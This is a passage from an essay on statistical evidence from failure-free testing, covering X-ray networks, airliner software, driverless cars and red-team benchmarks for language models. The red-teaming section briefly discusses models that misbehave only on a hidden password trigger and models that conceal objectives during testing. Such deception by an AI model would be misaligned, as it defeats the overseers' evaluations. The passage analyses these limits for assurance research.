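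This theory covers arguments that fall short of proof, unlike Goodenough's 1975 theorem with Gerhart. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons for doubting it and eliminate them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later formalised it. Graydon's *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) recounts Cohen's favourite illustration, Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put food on a piece of blue card and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have been following the card's smell or shape, so he varied those too. Unlike repeating the same trial, each variation could rule out a rival explanation.

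Goodenough and colleagues call a reason for doubt a defeater. A defeater may contradict the claim, discredit the evidence, or cast doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim. If someone has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, confidence in the claim is i/n, read as "i out of n". This can't be reduced like an ordinary fraction, because 2/4 leaves two doubts open and 1/2 leaves only one.

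The hospital might list four doubts about its claim:

- The network fails on at least one of 1,000 random images.
- The images do not represent the hospital's patients.
- The checker is wrong, either in the radiologists' labels or in the comparison with them.
- The hospital installed a different version from the one it tested.

The clean run removes the first doubt. If records of the random draw, a review of the checker and a comparison of the installed files remove the other three, the hospital reaches 4/4, meaning that no identified doubt remains, although someone may think of another later.

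Goodenough and colleagues think that a count of eliminated doubts gives a better picture than an ordinary probability of why a successful test should increase confidence. Their example is a program made of four blocks of code, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error so gross that it shows up whenever the block runs. Before any test, the program is already 99.6 per cent likely to be free of such errors. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this only to 99.9 per cent, while the count of eliminated doubts rises from 0/4 to 3/4.

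The count can also stay the same when it seems it should rise. Once 15,000 successful tests have removed a doubt about the failure rate, they say, another 15,000 add nothing. By the same reasoning, a second clean run of 1,000 would leave the hospital at 4/4. The extra tests could be of some use if the hospital made a stronger claim, such as that the network misreads fewer than 1.5 in 1,000, and listed the doubts about that claim.

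### Changing one fact at a time

The clean run seems to justify confidence on all four accounts, so the differences between them are hard to see until something is wrong with the test.

Suppose first that the tests could not have failed, because a mistake in the checking script makes it compare the network's answer with itself instead of with the radiologists' label. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define a program's testability as the probability that it will fail a test if it contains a fault. Here that probability is zero. A clean run was certain whether the network was good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the physicist should not change her belief. The hospital's rule would now certify every bad network, so its confidence level falls to zero. Severity also falls to zero, even if the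 testers sincerely tried to find errors. Mayo argues in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) that such an effort is not enough.

The hospital's count of eliminated doubts changes much less, from 4/4 to 3/4, because the doubt about the checker is open again. The doubt about misread images should reopen too, since the only evidence against it is gone, but Goodenough and colleagues count such doubts separately. In their four-block example, they credit a test with removing three doubts while the reliability of the checker that passed it is still in doubt.

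All these corrections depend on someone finding the mistake, and until then the hospital will go on quoting 95 per cent. The list of doubts has a practical advantage here because it includes "the checker is wrong", so somebody has to explain why the checker is right.

Suppose the script is repaired, but the tester stopped when the results looked good instead of settling on 1,000 images in advance. If one image had failed, she would have run 581 more and certified the network if those were clean, since one failure in 1,581 planned tests supports the same limit at the 95 per cent level. None failed, so she stopped at 1,000. Because she would have certified the network in either case, the chance of certifying one that misreads 3 in 1,000 images rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6. The confidence level of her procedure is therefore about 92 per cent. The severity of passing it also falls, because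 Mayo judges the whole method, including what the tester would have done with other results. If she had improvised instead of following a rule, nobody could work out the figure. Rubin (2025) makes this point about scientists who register a plan in advance and then depart from it when they see their sample, which raises the rate of false positives by an unknown amount.

The physicist's degree of belief does not change, because a good network still has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row and a bad one a 5 per cent chance, whatever the tester planned to do after a failure. The count of doubts doesn't change either, unless someone adds the stopping rule as a new doubt.

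Van Dongen and Sprenger offer a Bayesian account of severity in which it matters before the test. A test has higher expected evidential value when the hypothesis makes specific, risky predictions, so a Bayesian has good reason to design severe tests. Mayo objects that severity still doesn't affect the verdict after the test. She notes that her critics admit this, since they hold that the evidence counts the same however severely the tester conducted the test.

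If the hospital has the complete record, and the first 1,000 images really were clean, the tester's unused plan is no further evidence about the network, and the Bayesian answer seems right. But suppose she started again after every failure and reported only the final 1,000. Even a bad network would eventually have produced a clean report, so a Bayesian who knew this would dismiss the report too. A hospital that sees only the report has to ask about the stopping rule, whichever account it prefers.

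Finally, suppose that the tester left one known doubt untested. One in 50 of the hospital's X-rays comes from a portable machine used at the bedside, but the tester drew all 1,000 images from the main machine. The network could misread every bedside image, or 20 in every 1,000 of the hospital's X-rays, and still have passed. The calculated confidence level is still 95 per cent, although the calculation assumed a random draw from all patients. The calculated severity for the overall claim is also unchanged, but Mayo treats such a figure as provisional until someone has checked the assumptions behind it. For the narrower claim that the network can read bedside images, severity is zero. The physicist's belief about those images should stay at its prior, provided that she included them as a separate hypothesis.

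The gap is visible on the fourth account, because the hospital adds the portable machine to its list and drops to 4/5, but 4/5 looks like a minor shortfall. Graydon, who worked at NASA, argues that Cohen never meant people to count this way. Cohen ordered his tests by their power to refute a hypothesis, and each test included the earlier ones. Passing four was therefore better than passing three, though he did not say by how much. Without that order, a serious doubt counts the same as a silly one. Graydon gives the example of a report of software tests, where one doubt is that the testers ran the wrong version of the program and another is that a random memory error corrupted the report while someone was typing it.

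In later work that Graydon discusses, Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers would not bother to list trivial doubts, and that readers should look at the doubts that remain, not the fraction. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. In the four-block program, for example, the same successful test scores 3/4 if an analyst counts blocks but 1/2 if the analyst counts the two possible paths. Graydon knew of no study showing that such differences are small enough to ignore.

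Graydon's criticism applies more to the score than to the list. The hospital needs to know which doubt is still open and how much harm it could do. It would now learn more from a few hundred bedside images than from another 1,000 taken on the main machine.

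## How much confidence a run without failures gives

Suppose the hospital repeats its test with 1,000 X-rays drawn at random from all its patients, including bedside images, and the network again reads every one correctly. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this result supports the claim that the network misreads fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the hospital's X-rays. The short calculation behind that figure also shows why a run without errors is such weak evidence about rare failures.

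### Calculating the limit

Let θ be the network's failure rate on the hospital's patients. It reads one randomly drawn image correctly with probability 1 − θ. If the draws are independent, the probability that it reads n images in a row correctly is

(1 − θ)ⁿ

A network that misreads 1 image in 100 would pass 1,000 tests without an error only about 4 times in 100,000. The physicist's good network, which misreads 1 in 10,000, would do so 90 per cent of the time. The clean run therefore practically rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but is hardly evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

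The 95 per cent limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − θ)^1000 = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299

When θ is small, (1 − θ)ⁿ is very close to e^(−nθ), which equals 0.05 when nθ is 2.996, so the 95 per cent limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983. The 99 per cent limit is about 4.6/n. If one test fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

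The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so a hospital that wants to claim fewer than 3 misreadings in 10,000 needs 10,000 tests without a misreading.

### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian needs a prior as well. One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After n clean tests, the probability that the failure rate is below x is

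1 − (1 − x)^(n+1)

With 1,000 clean tests and x at 0.003, this comes to 95 per cent, so the Bayesian's degree of belief almost matches the confidence level. The probability that the network reads the next image correctly is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 1,001 in 1,002. The probability that it reads all of the next 1,001 images correctly is one half.

The uniform prior is a strange assumption for an X-ray network because it gives an even chance that the network misreads more than half its images, and only a 0.3 per cent chance that it misreads fewer than 3 in 1,000. Another default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on failure rates near zero and lowers the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate from 0.30 per cent to 0.19 per cent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of tests for automated driving, objects that this extra weight conflicts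 with the principle of treating all possibilities alike.

Default priors make a modest difference here because the claim is about as strong as the test, but the prior matters much more when the claim goes far beyond the test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Its buyers want an even chance that it will run for a million hours before its first failure. In two of the paper's examples, the assessor can reach that 50 per cent confidence only by having almost as much before the test, 46 per cent in one example and 49.9 per cent in the other.

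### Why nobody has to look inside

None of these formulas refers to how the network works. The chance in the calculation comes from the random draw of test images, and the network may give the same answer every time it sees the same image. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe ordinary programs in the same way. Software doesn't wear out, and on any given input it is either right or wrong. Its failures look random because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order.

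A pollster can likewise use a random sample to estimate how a city will vote without knowing why people vote as they do. The hospital still has to confirm that its sample was drawn at random, that the checker is reliable and that the installed version is the one it tested, but it can do so by examining its own procedures, without understanding the network's weights. If the accountant had drawn 1,000 tax returns at random from the calculator's customers, the accountant's and the hospital's runs without failures would support the same claim about failure rates, even though only the calculator's program is readable.

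Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, apply this kind of testing to deep neural networks, which they treat as black boxes. In their example, a hospital buys a network trained abroad and has to find out how well it reads local patients' scans. Scans are easy to collect, but labelling one correctly may require a biopsy, so the hospital can label only a small sample.

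Information from inside the network can reduce the number of images that need labels. Li and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer on all the unlabelled images, then chose a small set to label whose pattern of activity resembled that of the whole collection. This method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to estimate accuracy equally precisely. They also tried grouping images by how confident the network was in its answers. That worked very well when the network suited the new data, but much of the benefit disappeared when it didn't, which is when a hospital most needs the test. Simple random sampling may need more labels, but it gives a valid estimate without any information from inside the network.

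The estimate is valid only for the environment the sample came from. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a failure rate for another.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than an X-ray network. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The official figure excluded software faults, but they argue that a requirement based on risk analysis must cover failures from every cause. The requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

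By the rule of three, showing at the 95 per cent level that a program's failure rate is below one per billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini start from a prior meant to express ignorance and find that a program that has run for any period without failing has an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

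Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion for a control system that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The system handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. At that rate, one copy running around the clock would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

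Testing can take much less time when a system rarely receives new inputs. If a system receives one only once a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. A flight-control computer can't benefit from this, because it needs new inputs many times a second and already works close to its full speed.

Repairing faults as they cause failures can make a program more reliable, but the gains tend to shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system repaired in this way. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times the running time had made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent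 failures are usually found early, and those that remain cause failures rarely and so take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so testing can give confidence in the repaired program only if it runs for a long time without a failure.

Developers also point to their methods and past successes. Suppose a company has used the same method on eight similar products and all eight met their targets. If we start with no opinion about the method, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will too. That still leaves one chance in ten that the new product isn't ultra-reliable, and the formula assumes that the nine products are alike in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with a long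 run without failures would help, but not dramatically.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They say that their basic message still holds, but that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. It is not a fixed number such as 1 in 10,000, although their message is often read that way. Faster computers had also lowered it by making far more simulated tests possible. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. Three billion tests without a failure would show this, and a simulator that could run a thousand a second would finish them in about five weeks. After that many tests, the main doubts would be whether the simulator resembles the plant and whether the checker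 can be trusted to judge three billion results.

### Miles on the road

Driverless cars present the same problem with more familiar numbers. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that people drove in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are at least as safe. They used the clean-run formula with each mile as one test:

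number of miles = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

At 95 per cent confidence, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

Real cars will sometimes kill people, so a developer may want to measure their death rate. If the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² is about 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95 per cent interval. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

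Commoner events need fewer miles. People suffered 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the claim that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. (Cars already in service can accumulate far more miles.)

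### Adding what is known beforehand

A calculation based only on a failure-free run leaves out everything the assessor knew before the test, such as simulation results or the record of earlier designs. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify such a complete prior. In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) apply this method to driverless cars.

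Suppose the hospital's physicist is 90 per cent sure, from the supplier's record, that the network misreads no more than 1 image in 10,000. She wants to be 95 per cent sure that it misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior that fits her statement puts the 90 per cent exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, because a network that is only slightly too bad has the best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the odds that the network is good enough are

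9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

She needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 830 clean tests. The results for other starting points are as follows:

| Belief beforehand that the network misreads at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 80 per cent | 1,731 |
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| Not used (95 per cent confidence level) | 2,995 |

If the physicist had a strong prior, the hospital's 1,000 images would be enough, but with a weak prior she needs more tests than if she had ignored it and used a confidence level.

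Someone who is already 90 per cent sure that driverless cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers would need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that they are at least as safe. RAND's hypothetical fleet could drive that in three and a half years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but adds that the tests must use the same version of the software that goes on the road. Taken strictly, this requirement means that the count of miles must restart after every software update.

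The method gives no source for the 90 per cent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that using Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify driving fewer miles. The reduction comes from the earlier evidence, so an assessor who overstates that evidence will also overstate the result, even if the method is conservative in every other respect.

### Clean sheets for language models

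Developers of language models test them with **red-team evaluations**, in which people or programs send requests meant to provoke harmful answers. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the clean-run formula to work out what a developer learns when a model refuses every request in a benchmark. Kaur disagrees both with developers who present this result as proof of safety and with critics who think benchmarks are nearly worthless.

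Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. On one, it gives harmful answers at some unacceptable rate. On the other, it gives them half as often. The **evidential ceiling** is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between the two hypotheses on a given testing budget. When a benchmark is used to argue that a model is safe, the best possible result is a clean sheet, so the ceiling is the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet:

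((1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − unacceptable rate))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, the acceptable model is about 14 times as likely as the unacceptable one to complete AdvBench without a failure. Someone who began with even odds should then be 93 per cent sure that the model is the acceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3 and they should be 57 per cent sure. Reformatting or summarising the results can't raise the maximum confidence they justify, because it adds no new information about the model.

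Kaur also calculates how many prompts a test needs for an unacceptable model to have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. The test needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent | Prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
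| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur looked at eight collections of test prompts, and seven have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, so none reaches 2,995. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds that a model's failure rate is acceptable once the rate considered unacceptable falls below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur thinks developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Rates that low can still matter, because a model that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day.

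How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should require evidence that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, and 92,097 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

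Kaur claims that, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the safer model, so the comparison doesn't show that a run without failures outweighs evidence of danger. The less safe model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the safer one between two and three, so even one harmful answer is fewer than expected from either.

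#### Prompts that resemble one another

The figures above assume that the prompts are independent, but people often write benchmark prompts by filling in templates or rewording earlier ones. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

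1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If AdvBench were built that way, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones and would no longer reach 299. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, and chose the family sizes and correlations as illustrations instead of measuring them.

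A similar problem arises when testers ask the same question several times. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to its model Claude 2 produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That implies a rate between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Users receive one answer at a time, so the rate that matters to them is the share of answers that are harmful, which can't be calculated from the report.

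Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find this kind of confusion throughout red-teaming research. An attack's success rate depends on which harmful requests the testers use, how many attempts they allow and who judges the answers. If they count an attack as successful when any one of many attempts works, the same model looks more vulnerable than if they count single attempts. A harm rate therefore has no meaning unless the testers specify all three.

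#### Prompts that people actually send

Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real questions. A measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result.

This gap matters because a run without failures limits the harm rate only for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. It sets no limit on the harm rate in use unless there is some reason to connect the test prompts with the prompts the system receives in use. The measured gap is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the real questions came mostly from ordinary users, while benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers. Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still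 closely resemble a real attack. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that would show whether benchmarks resemble them.

In Frankl and colleagues' terms, a red-team benchmark is closer to debug testing than to operational testing. A harm rate of 1 in 100 on prompts designed to cause trouble may correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary use, or to a higher one among skilled attackers.

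#### More telling tests

The ceiling can rise if each test better separates good models from bad ones. Kaur imagines a team of experts who would get harmful answers from 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails to get a harmful answer from a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide the same evidence when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000. A team that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones provides far less evidence when it fails.

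The 90 and 10 per cent figures are invented, and a developer would have to measure such rates on models known to be unsafe or safe. The whole campaign also counts as one test, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the last answer, has not run a hundred independent tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Kaur's calculation uses only whether each answer was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Even a tiny probability can be measured by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Among prompts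 that have produced no harmful answer, some may be much more likely to produce one than others.

Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, so the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

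To check the method, the researchers had a language model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them, and used the results from small sets of requests to forecast the results for large ones. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Forecasts of the risk from the worst single prompt, across all the set sizes tried, were that close 72 per cent of the time. The method underestimated that prompt's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results.

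A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful to a developer whose only other evidence is a test run without failures. It depends on two assumptions that the developer can't check from such a run. The later prompts must come from the same source as the test prompts, so the method doesn't cover an attacker who thinks of something new. The risk must also rise gradually from one prompt to another. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, prompts without the password may all have an elicitation probability near zero, and their trend doesn't reveal the risk. The mistyped tax calculator has the same problem, since no result for a taxable income above 10,000 is closer to failure than any other.

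### Rules that ask for more

Laws and official guidelines on AI increasingly call for evidence about the dangers that are hardest to test for. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and examined seven closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that these laws and frameworks increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot help cause a catastrophe, but that the accepted evidence is mostly documents and tests of behaviour.

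They call the mismatch the audit gap. For each instrument, they compared how much access to a model its claims would require with how much outside evaluators usually get. Access ranges from seeing only the model's answers to inspecting its weights. For all seven instruments, evaluators lacked the access that at least one claim required. Singapore's testing framework came closest, because many of its claims concern narrow properties that evaluators can test from the outside. An earlier California bill would have required a third party to determine safety, but the law that replaced it dropped this requirement and kept the claims about catastrophic risk.

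These ratings depend on judgement. A company may satisfy a law with documents alone, so Seth and Sankarapu have to infer what access someone would need to verify a claim. They also accept that tests of behaviour are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness, or for showing that a model has a particular ability.

Seth and Sankarapu's central argument, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is that a model that conceals an objective during every test leaves the same record as a model with no such objective. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so more tests of the same kind don't help. In Kaur's problem, by contrast, three million tests without a failure would at least rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal workings as well, though they concede that the available methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for this limit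 of testing.

The argument is weaker if the model can't tell a test from real use. A hidden objective that affected one answer in 100 would then almost certainly show up in 1,000 random tests, if the checker could recognise it. A run without failures would be evidence that the model acts on any such objective only rarely, but it wouldn't show that the model has none.

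## Opacity and the step from tested to untested cases

The hospital knows how the network read its 1,000 test images, but it needs to know how the network will read next month's patients' images. The clean-run formula relies on a random draw to get from the tested images to the new ones, and it uses no information about how the network works. Many people find this hard to accept. They think that if nobody can explain why a system passed its tests, nobody has a reason to expect it to keep passing. They worry even more when the checker is a language model that nobody understands either.

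Written out in steps, this worry is the **argument from opacity**:

1. A clean run supports claims about untested cases only if the test inputs were representative or the system treats similar inputs alike, and only if the system and its use stay the same and the checker is sound.
2. To be confident about untested cases, people need reasons to believe that these conditions hold.
3. Only an understanding of the system and the checker can supply such reasons.
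4. With deep learning, people understand neither the system nor the checker.
5. Therefore, passing tests does not justify confidence about untested cases.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### What a clean run takes for granted

A tester who draws inputs at random from the operational profile can estimate how often a system fails even if it treats similar inputs differently. If a network failed on every image whose pixel values add up to a prime number, a large random sample would still show roughly how often it fails. But if the tester picks the inputs herself, what she can infer about untested inputs depends on the system treating similar inputs alike. When the accountant checks one tax return with large deductions, he learns about other such returns only if the class is homogeneous, meaning all right or all wrong.

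Both testers also assume that nothing important changes after the test. The hospital might install an update, buy a new X-ray machine, or start to see patients with a disease that used to be rare. Both also rely on the checker being right. If the radiologists who labelled the images missed the same early cases of pneumonia as the network, the test would show no errors and the patients would still go untreated.

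As with random sampling, the hospital can check many of these things without looking inside the network. Even someone who understood the network completely could not use that knowledge to predict which patients will arrive next month.

This is already a problem for the third premise, but its defenders can still make the narrower claim that people need to understand a system when they want to draw conclusions about cases that a random sample does not represent. Examples are failures too rare to appear in the sample and patients at a hospital that took no part in the test.

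### Where the rival views disagree

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process is reliable. They therefore deny that confidence needs reasons of this kind. Statisticians who rely on random sampling agree that reasons are needed, but they think that knowing how they drew the sample can provide them, without an understanding of the system.

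Other critics attack the fourth premise. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll denies that any computer system is wholly beyond understanding. Engineers who build checkers simple enough to read and prove correct argue only that the checker need not be opaque. Popper would have accepted the conclusion and applied it to every system, understood or not, because he thought that passing tests, however many, never makes a claim about untested cases probable.

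Another response is to accept the premises but question what makes deep learning special. If people don't really understand ordinary software either, the argument would also rule out confidence in banking systems and aircraft controls. To judge this response, it helps to know what understanding contributes when people have it.

### One branch of the tax calculator

The correct version of the tax calculator has two branches:

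If taxable income is at most 10,000, tax = 0.

Otherwise, tax = 0.20 × (taxable income − 10,000).

Suppose a tester who can't see the code enters a taxable income of 40,000 and gets the right answer, 6,000. A program that wrongly charged 15 per cent on everything would give the same result. She tries 20,000 and gets 2,000, which rules that program out. She still hasn't ruled out a program that follows the law everywhere except at 50,000. However many incomes she tries, there will be a program that gets all of them right and some other income wrong.

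A tester who can read the code knows that every taxable income above 10,000 goes through the second branch. He also knows that this branch only subtracts one fixed number and multiplies by another, so its result must have the form ax + b, where x is the taxable income. Two results are enough to find a and b:

a = (6,000 − 2,000) / (40,000 − 20,000) = 0.20

b = 6,000 − 0.20 × 40,000 = −2,000

The law sets the tax at 0.20 × (x − 10,000), which equals 0.20x − 2,000. The two formulas are the same, so the two tests cover every income in the branch. We would learn nothing more from another 998 tests there, except perhaps about things the code doesn't show, such as how the machine rounds very large numbers.

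The tester also had to know the law. In the mistyped calculator, the condition reads "equals 10,000", so incomes of 9,000 and 40,000 go through the same branch. The same two tests would still pass, but the law treats these incomes differently, so the answer is right for one and wrong for the other. A tester can let one input stand for others only if he knows that both the program and the specification treat them the same way.

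### Definitions of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know all of this. The tax calculator is opaque to a customer who hasn't read its code, but not essentially opaque, because the customer could learn to read the code.

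This definition sets a high standard for transparency, since a process is opaque to anyone who is missing even one relevant detail. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person may know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm the program as a whole follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

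Someone can have all three kinds of transparency for the tax calculator. For the X-ray network, the hospital's engineers can have a good deal of run transparency, because they can record the value of every neuron as it processes an image. They can also read the short program that multiplies the weights and adds up the results. But they lack functional transparency, because they can't state the rule by which the network tells pneumonia from healthy lungs. They would need that rule to say which untested images resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.

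Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, defines opacity differently. He calls software transparent when its users can readily observe its behaviour, and opaque when it works out of their view and produces results whose correctness isn't obvious. He applies this distinction to tasks rather than whole programs. Inserting a character in a word processor is transparent because the user sees it appear, while changing the page layout is more opaque because a subtle mistake may go unnoticed. On this definition, opacity is mainly a difficulty in checking results. A network that located lost keys could be as hard to interpret as the X-ray network, but its owner could easily tell when it was wrong.

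### Too many paths to follow

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that nobody can survey most ordinary software either. They call each possible route through a program's instructions a path, and the number of such routes its **path complexity**. Every if-then instruction can double the number. If a program has M lines and a two-way branch every N lines, it has about

2^(M/N)

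paths. They estimate that typical software has a branch about every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has 2^100 paths, or roughly 10^30. Testing one a second would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe. Most of the scientific software they have in mind is longer than 50,000 lines.

They put the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they equate with 100 million paths and five to ten years of testing. The limit should be nearer 275 lines, because a program with 30 branches has just over a billion paths, which would take 34 years to test at one a second. The formula also counts some paths that no input can follow. If one instruction checks whether an income is above 10,000 and a later one checks whether it is above 50,000, no income can fail the first check and pass the second. Neither correction makes much difference to a program with thousands of branches.

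Symons and Horner also maintain that ordinary statistics can't justify the step from tested to untested cases. In a science that uses no software, they say, a random sample of about 100 is often enough to describe how errors are distributed. Nobody can assume that software errors are that regular, because a single condition can make a program execute entirely different instructions, so the only general way to learn their distribution is to test every path.

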